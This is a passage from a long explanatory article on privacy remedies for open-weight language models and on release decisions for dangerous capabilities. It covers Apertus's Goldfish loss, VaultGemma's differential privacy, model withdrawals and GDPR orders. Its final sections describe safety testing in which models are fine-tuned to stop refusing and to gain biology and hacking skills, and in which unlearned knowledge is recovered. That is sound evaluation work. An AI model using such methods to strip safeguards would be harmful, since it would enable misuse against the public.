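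Next, the team searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. It skipped mathematical and programming data, where the search produced too many false alarms. "Mia Müller has lied" contains none of these, so it would pass through unchanged. Names are much harder to remove, because software would have to distinguish a private Mia Müller from a politician of the same name. If it deleted every name, the model would learn nothing about public figures.

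The team also used classifiers to score documents for violence, abuse and several kinds of bias, then dropped the 5 percent rated most toxic in each of nine languages, including German. This filter might remove a page that insults Mia, but probably not one that calmly accuses her of lying.

### A training method that skips tokens

Apertus's developers changed the usual error measure to a variant called the Goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in 50:

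loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if the software leaves out token xᵢ and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens it includes. The model still uses an omitted token as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict that token at that point.

The software must leave out the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would learn them the next time. It decides whether to count each token using a hash, a number calculated from the preceding 50 tokens, so the same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision.

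To reproduce a long passage, the model has to predict every omitted token, and a 500-token passage contains about ten. If the model gave each of them a probability of 0.1 instead of nearly 1, the probability of the whole passage would fall by a factor of ten billion. Some omitted tokens are easy to predict from grammar, so the real effect is smaller.

Short passages get much less protection. If the software leaves out each token with a 2 percent probability, the chance that it leaves out none of n tokens is 0.98ⁿ. For the four tokens after "Mia Müller" in Hamburg's German example, this is 92 percent, so the method would usually omit none of the accusation. The Swiss National AI Institute states that the method "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. This claim is too strong, since about 13 percent of 100-token passages would have no omitted token.

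### How much Apertus memorised

The team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, to the training data between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the finished models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. It measured the similarity with ROUGE-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order (gaps are allowed), divided by the length of the original.

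Passages the models had never seen scored about 0.18, because any two English texts share some words. Passages they had seen 128 times scored almost the same. When the 70-billion-weight model always chose the most likely token, the average rose only from 0.178 to 0.188. That model often fell into repetitive loops, which could have kept the scores low, so the team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text became as varied as normal prose, but the scores stayed low.

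These are good average results for long passages, but 22 of the 10,672 passages scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web in slightly different versions. A difference of one token changes the hash for the next 50 positions, so the software leaves out different tokens in each version, and the model can learn from one version what it missed in the other. If the two selections are independent, the software leaves out a given token in both versions only once in 2,500 cases.

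The same gaps would remain in every exact copy of the page about Mia, but they would soon disappear if websites changed the line breaks or added a few words when copying it. The tests also counted only matching words and used novels and poems, so they are weak evidence for short statements about private people. The weights are public, so researchers could apply Cooper and colleagues' probability calculation to such statements.

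The Goldfish loss doesn't stop a model from learning facts, and its developers wouldn't want it to. In a test that Xu and colleagues ran on short factual questions, the 70-billion-weight Apertus 1.0 answered 27 percent correctly and 54 percent incorrectly. Its successor did slightly worse, answering 23 percent correctly and 60 percent incorrectly. So a model can retain information about a person without reproducing a training page, and it can invent something false about her. The Apertus team tested the original models by hand for risks including claims about private people, and found nothing it thought serious enough to delay the release.

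The precautions don't seem to have hurt Apertus's performance much. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the larger model's download page, the model averaged 67.5 percent on six tests of general language understanding, against 67.3 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The chat version scored well below Meta's newer Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, but nothing links that gap to the privacy measures.

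### The promised file of hashes

Mia may discover the accusation only after people have downloaded Apertus. In the original use policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the Swiss National AI Institute promised to deal with such cases through "a file with hash values" that would reflect the deletion requests it had received. Users could apply the file as an output filter, and the institute strongly advised them to download and apply it every six months.

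The policy doesn't set out the filter's design, but it would presumably work like this:

1. Mia asks the institute to delete her data, and the institute calculates a hash of the text to block, such as her name. It puts the hash in the file and leaves out the name.
2. A company running Apertus downloads the file and adds the filter to its own software.
3. When the model generates an answer, the software calculates the hash of each word or short run of words.
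4. If a hash matches one in the file, the software masks those words before the user sees them.

Nobody can read the names directly from such a file, which partly addresses the CNIL's concern about publishing a blacklist. But anyone with a list of common names can hash each one and look for matches, and a home computer can test millions quickly. Adding a secret code to the hashes wouldn't help, because everyone who runs the filter would need the code. Someone who found Mia's name this way would know that she had probably complained, and could question an unfiltered copy of the model about her.

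The institute would also have to choose what to hash. A hash of her full name would block harmless statements about every Mia Müller. A hash of "Mia Müller has lied" would miss "Mia Müller is a liar", since even a small change in wording produces a completely different hash. It would also miss translations, and Apertus can write in hundreds of languages. The institute could hash many variants, but it couldn't foresee every way a model might repeat the accusation.

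The filter is also optional. The CNIL accepts filters only if nobody can circumvent them, and users can choose not to install this one. Even users who follow the advice might wait six months for an update that includes Mia, whereas the GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to her request.

The policy tells each user that they process personal data "as independent controller". This is probably correct for a company that builds a chatbot on Apertus, because the company decides what the chatbot is for. Mia could then send the company an erasure request, and the company would find it hard to explain why it had ignored a free filter. But the clause can't relieve the institute of its responsibilities, because the institute decided to train and publish the model. The clause also doesn't make a hobbyist a controller if the household exemption covers them.

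The model's permissive licence allows redistribution, and a participant in the forum thread noted that people who receive a redistributed copy need not accept the policy.

In any case, no output filter was available to install in late July 2026, ten months after the release. The download page still carried the notice "Currently no output filter is provided", with a request to check back regularly. Perhaps nobody had made a request that called for a filter. According to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by the beginning of September. One person can account for many downloads, but any filter issued now would still have to reach a very large number of copies.

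### New weights twice a year

The developers changed their approach with version 1.5, released in July 2026. The new download page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, again offers no filter. The team instead aims to respond to deletion requests by updating the filters for its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new weights every six months.

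This would be a better remedy if the team retrained the model from scratch without the deleted pages. For version 1.5, it instead trained the original weights further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. If the original weights had retained something about Mia, filtering her page out of the additional text would not have removed it. At most, the new text would have overwritten it, much as the Cologne court expected information to fade from Meta's models.

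The Gutenberg tests provide some evidence against relying on further training to erase memorised text. Among the most strongly memorised 5 percent of passages, the models reproduced those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training more closely than those added later. The two sets contained different texts, which may explain the difference. Still, several trillion tokens of further training had not erased the older passages.

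Members of the team told the IT company ti8m that they planned a completely new model for the end of 2026. If they remove the pages people have complained about and train from fresh weights, this would be real retraining, and all the requests would share its cost. On 20 November, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website still listed version 1.5 as current.

The team has at least made users easier to contact. People who download 1.5 must accept the use policy and share their email address and username. Xu and colleagues point out that this lets the team send updates to those who deploy the model, though not to people who get the file elsewhere.

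### What differential privacy guarantees

VaultGemma is a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights. Google trained it on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, but with differential privacy from the beginning. Some developers use differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) points out that this can create a false sense of security, because the data from the model's original training remain at risk.

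The guarantee compares two training datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The numbers ε and δ limit how much one record can affect the trained model, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Here, a record is a sequence, one of the stretches of text that software divides the training data into.

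Suppose D contains one sequence about Mia and D′ doesn't. Let S be the set of models that complete "Mia Müller has" with "lied" at least 20 percent of the time. Since e² is about 7.4, the probability of getting such a model with her sequence is at most about 7.4 times the probability without it, plus about one in nine billion for δ. If one training run in a million would produce such a model without her sequence, at most about 7.4 in a million would do so with it. The EDPB suggests the same comparison for inferences, but differential privacy limits the difference in advance, so nobody has to train a second model to measure it.

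A factor of 7.4 is less reassuring if the question is only whether her page was in the training data. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was could become up to 88 percent sure after examining the model.

Google achieved the guarantee with DP-SGD, an altered form of gradient descent. The software calculates how each sequence would change the weights and scales the change down if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds together the changes from many sequences, plus enough random noise to hide the contribution of any one sequence.

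Because the guarantee covers every possible S, it also covers whatever people do with the published weights. They can compress the model or fine-tune it on unrelated text without making Mia's sequence affect the result more than the formula allows. Unlearning doesn't guarantee this, as Deeb and Roger's experiments showed. If Google later trained another version without her sequence and with fresh noise, comparing the two wouldn't get around the limit either. But the guarantee doesn't cover new data. If a newspaper fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy on an archive that contained the accusation, the resulting model could memorise it.

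### People who appear in several sequences

The guarantee protects sequences, and one person can appear in many. If five sequences mention Mia, because other sites copied the page or because a long article about her fills several sequences, they can be removed one at a time. Each removal allows another factor of e²:

e² × e² × e² × e² × e² = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

The small additional term grows as well, from about one in nine billion to one in 2.6 million. In the example above, the chance of a model that repeats the accusation could rise from one in a million to about 2.2 percent. With seven sequences, the factor is about 1.2 million, so the formula no longer puts any limit on that chance.

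These figures are upper limits, so a model trained on five copies of the page would not necessarily be 22,000 times as likely to repeat it. The true effect could be small, but Google could no longer use the formula to show that.

Google could in principle treat all the text about one person as a single record, so that the guarantee covered everything in the dataset about Mia. It would first have to find all the text that mentions her and work out which Mia Müller each passage refers to. That would involve analysing personal data on an enormous scale to protect it. Removing duplicates before training is more practical and would reduce the number of sequences about her, but it wouldn't remove articles written independently of one another.

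### Tests of VaultGemma and its performance

Google took about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model reproduced none of them, even approximately, while comparable models trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, of the University of Illinois, thought this test was too easy. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, they point out that most of Google's samples probably appeared only once, and that models almost never memorise such text. They instead tested models on about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset. The table gives the share of these passages that each model completed.

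| Model | Exact, one attempt | Up to 10% different, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma memorised about 30 percent less than the two models closest to it in size, a modest improvement for such a strong formal guarantee. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, but in one case it completed a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that nobody could guess. These results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which was never strong for text that appears many times in the training data. Google's result of zero would therefore be poor evidence in a dispute about a widely copied accusation.

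The researchers also sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is", using ten common first names. Two answers contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. One gave a council employee's full name, correct employer and working email address. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove memorisation, since they couldn't check the training data.

The protection greatly reduces performance. Diwan and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable on several tests to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the added noise makes training less stable. VaultGemma's developers accept that a gap remains between private and ordinary models, but argue that it can be narrowed systematically. For now, a developer who wants to publish a competitive general-purpose chatbot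 would find it hard to accept this loss.

### Mia's position under each approach

VaultGemma protects Mia better if the accusation appears on a single page. She doesn't have to notice the page before training, persuade the site's operator to opt out, or rely on strangers to install anything. Apertus has probably not memorised her page either, but its developers can't promise this, and their training method does little to prevent memorisation of such a short sentence.

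If many sites have repeated the accusation, neither design gives her much assurance. Apertus handles exact copies better because the gaps fall in the same places in each one, whereas every copy weakens VaultGemma's guarantee.

Apertus makes it easier for her to gather evidence. Its developers publish or link to all the training data, so she can find out whether her page is there and how many versions exist. She can then test the weights with prompts taken from those versions. However, the public datasets contain further copies of the accusation. Swiss AI tells people with removal requests to contact the datasets' owners or Swiss AI itself, so she may have to write to several organisations.

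Differential privacy would also help Google answer a request to erase data from VaultGemma's weights. The model as a whole might still fail the EDPB's test for anonymity because celebrities appear in thousands of training sequences. But if only one sequence mentioned Mia, Google would have a strong argument that the weights contained nothing about her to erase. She could still ask Google to delete the page from its training data.

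Neither approach prevents a model from generating an accusation against her by chance. Differential privacy limits only the effect of including her sequence in training, so a model that would have called her a liar without it still satisfies the formula. A filter on her name could block such output in products whose operators install one.

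## Attempts to withdraw published models

In August 2024, Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, eight months after researchers had found links to images of child sexual abuse in the model's training data. Two years later, Hugging Face still hosted other people's copies. US regulators have ordered several companies to delete whole models, but the companies had not published those models. EU authorities also have the power to order the deletion of whole models. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on blockchains address a similar problem, because a blockchain also exists in many copies that nobody can easily change. They mostly advise against putting personal data on a blockchain.

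### Illegal images in the training data

LAION-5B is an index of links to billions of images on the web, with captions. The nonprofit LAION published it, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Each developer had to download the images from the original sites.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. According to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to look at the material. They reported the matches to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gives the total as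 3,226 suspected instances, of which others had validated 1,008. Fingerprints can match only images already catalogued, so there may have been more.

LAION took the dataset down at once. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Changing the dataset did not alter the models that developers had already trained, so the Stanford report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), had also recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless they had added safeguards.

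The investigation examined the dataset rather than the weights, so it did not establish whether the model had memorised any particular picture. The case for withdrawal rested on how developers had made the model and how people were using it. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by a child safety nonprofit, explains that a model can produce such material in two ways. It may have learned from abuse images, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Retraining the model without the illegal images would address only the first.

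### How the official copy disappeared

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, building on work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI provided the computing power. There was an early dispute over whether Runway had the right to publish the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face marked the rights as disputed and said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and the model stayed online.

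In 2024 two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai why they still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5. They describe the replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face did not answer directly, but said it did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use a different version, designed to suppress inappropriate images. On 29 August the model's official page disappeared. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model and suggested they ask Runway.

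Runway told journalists that this was a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. Harris had contacted the company only days before, which suggests that his questions had some effect, but Runway has not confirmed this.

### What the removal changed

Harris and Willner cite a count of more than six million downloads from the official page in the month before the removal, which made the model the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. Many of these downloads were probably made by software that automatically fetched the file from Runway's address when needed. That software would have stopped working until somebody changed the address.

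Finding a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 was not difficult after Runway withdrew it. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the user aki0327 wanted to train the model further but found only an error page. Another user replied with the address of a repository that had the same content. Hugging Face still hosted at least two more copies in the summer of 2026. *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is labelled an "archival re-upload", and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* is described as a mirror of the version Runway had withdrawn.

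Other hosts did less. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had removed the model. Civitai told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data Runway had used and would act only on evidence of misuse. It also offered hundreds of the model's derivatives. This is hard to reconcile with the child safety principles Civitai had signed a few months earlier, which include limiting the distribution of models that people use to make abuse material. Hugging Face's record is mixed. When Thorn told it that a user had uploaded what appeared to be a copy of LAION-5B, the company disabled access after going through its moderation process.

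A withdrawal can also warn businesses. Under the EDPB's opinion on AI models, a company that builds a service on someone else's model should check where the training data came from. A clear notice on the old page would have made that check easier, but Runway said only that the model was old and did not mention the training data.

The removal did not affect files people already had, or models made from them. Thorn reports that offenders most often used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. It thinks that even if the original developers had cleaned their data properly, the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists had been equally careful.

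### Other withdrawals

In February 2023, Meta began to supply the weights of its first LLaMA model, but only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a link appeared on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but BitTorrent has no central server from which the file could be removed. The CNIL's suggestion that developers collect contact details would have been of limited use here, because Meta's list of approved researchers did not cover everyone who obtained the weights through the leak.

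Microsoft's researchers withdrew WizardLM-2, a language model, within a day or so of publishing it in April 2024. They explained that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, which the company required before a release. By then other people had copied the model, and they re-uploaded it. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had less legal leverage than Meta. The outcome was much the same for both companies, because a developer can enforce its rights only against people it can find.

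Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still online on Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page in September 2025. It later disappeared along with related versions, and users who noticed found no explanation. One of them posted a short program to download unofficial copies of four versions, about 101 gigabytes in all.

The most relevant case for a private person involves models made specifically to imitate someone. Civitai banned these in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If one of them imitated Mia, she would not need an extraction experiment to show that it related to her, because under the EDPB's opinion a model designed to supply information about a person cannot be anonymous. Her claim would be much stronger than the one she has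 over a general language model, but she would have to make it again on every site where the file appeared.

### American orders to delete models

So far, the developer or the host decided whether to withdraw the model. An authority can take that decision away from them.

The Californian company Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that it had misled users about its use of face recognition. It had also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Under a settlement that the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

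The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it settled with Rite Aid over the pharmacy chain's use of face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

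These orders do not depend on the question that has divided European regulators. The FTC did not have to show that Everalbum's model had memorised any faces, only that the company had built it with data obtained or kept by deceiving people. The aim was to stop the company from profiting from the model. Harris and Willner argue similarly about Stable Diffusion 1.5, objecting to any use of a model trained on abuse images, including harmless uses.

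The orders could work because the companies held the models. Everalbum could find every copy on its own systems, and the FTC could penalise it if it kept one. The third parties in Rite Aid's case were businesses it had dealt with and could contact. If Everalbum had put its model on Hugging Face in 2020, it could have complied fully with the same order and the model could still have been widely used.

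### What European authorities can order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority ban processing, temporarily or permanently. The authority can also order a controller to erase personal data and notify the recipients. The EDPB notes in its opinion that an authority can order erasure on its own initiative, so the person whose data is involved would not have to send a request first.

The opinion applies these powers to models whose developers had no legal basis for training on personal data. The authority might order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider how serious the infringement was, how much personal data it involved, what risks people face, and whether the measure is technically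 and financially feasible. It can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

Publication makes this assessment harder. An authority could regard the infringement as more serious because anyone can obtain the data. But deleting the developer's copy protects people less than it would if the model were private, because other copies survive, and it harms the developer just as much. A developer could argue that destroying its only authorised version would be a heavy penalty with little benefit to Mia. This argument is weaker against an order to stop distributing the old weights and replace them with retrained ones. That order would at least prevent new downloads from the official page and give businesses a corrected version to switch to.

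The order would bind only the developer. If a German company were running the old weights, an authority would have to find out about the company and then issue a separate order against it. The American orders could apply to a model because of its origin, but a European order against this second company would be easier to justify if the weights still contained personal data, since the EDPB accepts that unlawful training need not affect the use of a model that is truly anonymous.

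### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its language model R1 and offered the model through a website and an app. Within days, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

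Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that DeepSeek sent German users' data to China without showing that the data would be adequately protected there. She asked the company to change this or withdraw the app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. She did so under the notice procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act, which required the platforms to decide what to do.

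The weights stayed available throughout, but this doesn't mean that either action failed, because both authorities were concerned with what DeepSeek did with the data of people using its service, such as the questions they typed. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data. However, if Mia's complaint were that R1 repeated an accusation from its training data, removing the app from every phone in Europe would not help her, because other companies could still offer a model with the same weights.

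Kamp's approach might still be useful to her. Hugging Face also stores files for other people, so an authority could presumably report a set of weights to it in the same way. The company would then have to judge whether a file of numbers was illegal, which is much harder than judging a photograph or an app that sends data abroad. A formal finding against the developer would make that judgment easier. Exact copies would be simple to find, because identical files have identical hashes whatever their names. Tracing compressed or fine-tuned versions would require other methods.

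### Personal data in a record that nobody can alter

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, such as Bitcoin payments, with copies kept on many computers called nodes. Each block in the record has a cryptographic link to the one before it, so the other nodes will detect a change to an old entry. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July, cover what happens when such a record contains personal data.

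Removing an entry would require every node to update or delete its copy, and the EDPB warns that some copies of the original might survive even then. It still maintains that technical impossibility "cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". It cites its own 2024 report on ChatGPT for this, so it had already applied the principle to a language model.

According to the guidelines, organisations must build in the rights to erasure and objection from the design stage. They should generally not put personal data on a blockchain, and should use a public one only if some purpose of the processing requires public access. If they need a blockchain, they should keep the data elsewhere. A university could hold Mia's diploma in its own database and put only a hash of it, calculated with a secret key, on the chain. If she later had a right to erasure, the university would delete the diploma and the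 key, and nobody should then be able to connect the remaining hash with her. The EDPB allows an exception for information that has to stay public for as long as the chain exists, but the organisation must justify this and assess the risks first.

The EDPB says that an organisation that did not plan for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain to comply with the limits on storage. During the public consultation, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that this overlooks the basic way blockchains operate. Other respondents complained that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) lists the view that immutability overrides the GDPR as a misinterpretation. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the final text differs very little from the draft.

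The guidelines do not discuss model weights, but much of their reasoning also applies to them. A developer that publishes weights similarly chooses an irreversible form of distribution before anyone asks for erasure. If the weights contain Mia's data, "we can't get the copies back" is a poor defence, because the developer knew this when it uploaded the file. The EDPB prefers blockchains that only approved participants can use, and the equivalent for a model is to host it or give the weights only to known recipients.

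Some differences favour the developer. Someone who writes Mia's name into a blockchain knows that it will stay there word for word, whereas a developer that trains on a web page usually does not know whether the weights have retained anything from it. The advice to keep personal data out of the permanent record is also harder for a developer to follow. It could keep some facts in a separate database that the model searches, and delete them on request, but it cannot teach a model to write about the world without any text that mentions people.

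Replacing weights is easier than changing a blockchain in one respect, because a company that runs a language model can switch to a new version without asking anyone else who has the old one. A blockchain's nodes have to agree on a single record, so one node cannot correct it alone.

Separating the infringement from the remedy makes it easier to reconcile the EDPB's strict position on impossibility with the CNIL's position, which lets developers refuse to retrain a model if the cost would be disproportionate, and with the EDPB's own opinion, in which feasibility is a factor. A developer that published Mia's data unlawfully has still committed an infringement, even if nobody can recall the file. An authority choosing between a fine, a ban on further distribution and an order to delete the model can still consider what each would achieve.

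## Release decisions for models with dangerous capabilities

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take back dangerous knowledge in them, just as it can't take back an accusation against Mia Müller. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful use and concluded that they didn't reach its danger threshold. Researchers reported the same month that a model trained without texts on biological threats is much harder to teach that material later than a model whose developers tried to suppress it after training. The experience with erasure is a good reason to deal with dangerous capabilities before release, but it doesn't show which models are too dangerous to publish.

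### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open models had usually tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Those tests reveal little about what people can do with published weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead estimated how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger of its two gpt-oss models.

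The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused, and found it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version, with access to a web browser, to do as well as possible on biology tasks related to creating threats, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

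OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI assessed this indirectly, using tests of related knowledge and comparing the scores with those of experts, which it lists in the paper and in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
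|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find | 80% | Below |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

OpenAI had already placed its hosted model o3 below High. o3 outscored the fine-tuned gpt-oss on all but one of these tests, where it trailed by a point. The hacking version of gpt-oss also scored below o3, and no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

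OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what open models could already do. In tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when that work began. Two more open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was testing. At least one open model then scored at or near the level of the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

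OpenAI did not fine-tune these rivals for harmful use, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other limits would make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, and they acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Their estimate is a worst case only for the methods they tried in the summer of 2025, and the published weights will still be available when better methods exist.

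### What the outside reviewers could check

Three outside parties reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations, 17 of which came from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

One of METR's urgent requests concerned the test on published laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, so a model's classification could depend heavily on this one. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

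METR's remaining concern was the threshold for High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders who examine the scores therefore cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its statement before publication. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider someone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. This omission seems serious because people routinely publish derivatives of open models.

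The findings on hacking quickly became outdated, and a developer that repeated OpenAI's test now could not count on such a reassuring result. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Anthropic did not publish that model's weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

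### Training without the dangerous texts

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The halving had little visible effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program searched the documents for listed words, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, they used a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to decide whether to remove it. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every such document, about 8 percent of the main dataset. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much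 computing power as training.

The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test with no options in the prompt. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

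The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores on biological threats, although it quickly weakened the best of the safeguards added after training. A company that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own documents would therefore be much less likely to undo the protection by accident.

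O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment and skill. They think good training material would be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone supplies. When researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made this harder. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers point out that if a text is easy to find, the attacker could simply read it without the model. That is true of a single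 abstract, but a much more capable model might help a novice understand and combine many papers.

The models in the experiment were weaker than other open models of the same size, so it doesn't show how well filtering training data would work on a leading model. Filtering also seems better suited to removing precise knowledge than general tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that this did not reliably make models safer.

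### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Filtering requires a developer to know before training what to leave out, whereas unlearning would let the developer decide later and avoid the cost of a new training run. But in experiments that included hazardous knowledge, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, and later work has not overturned that result.

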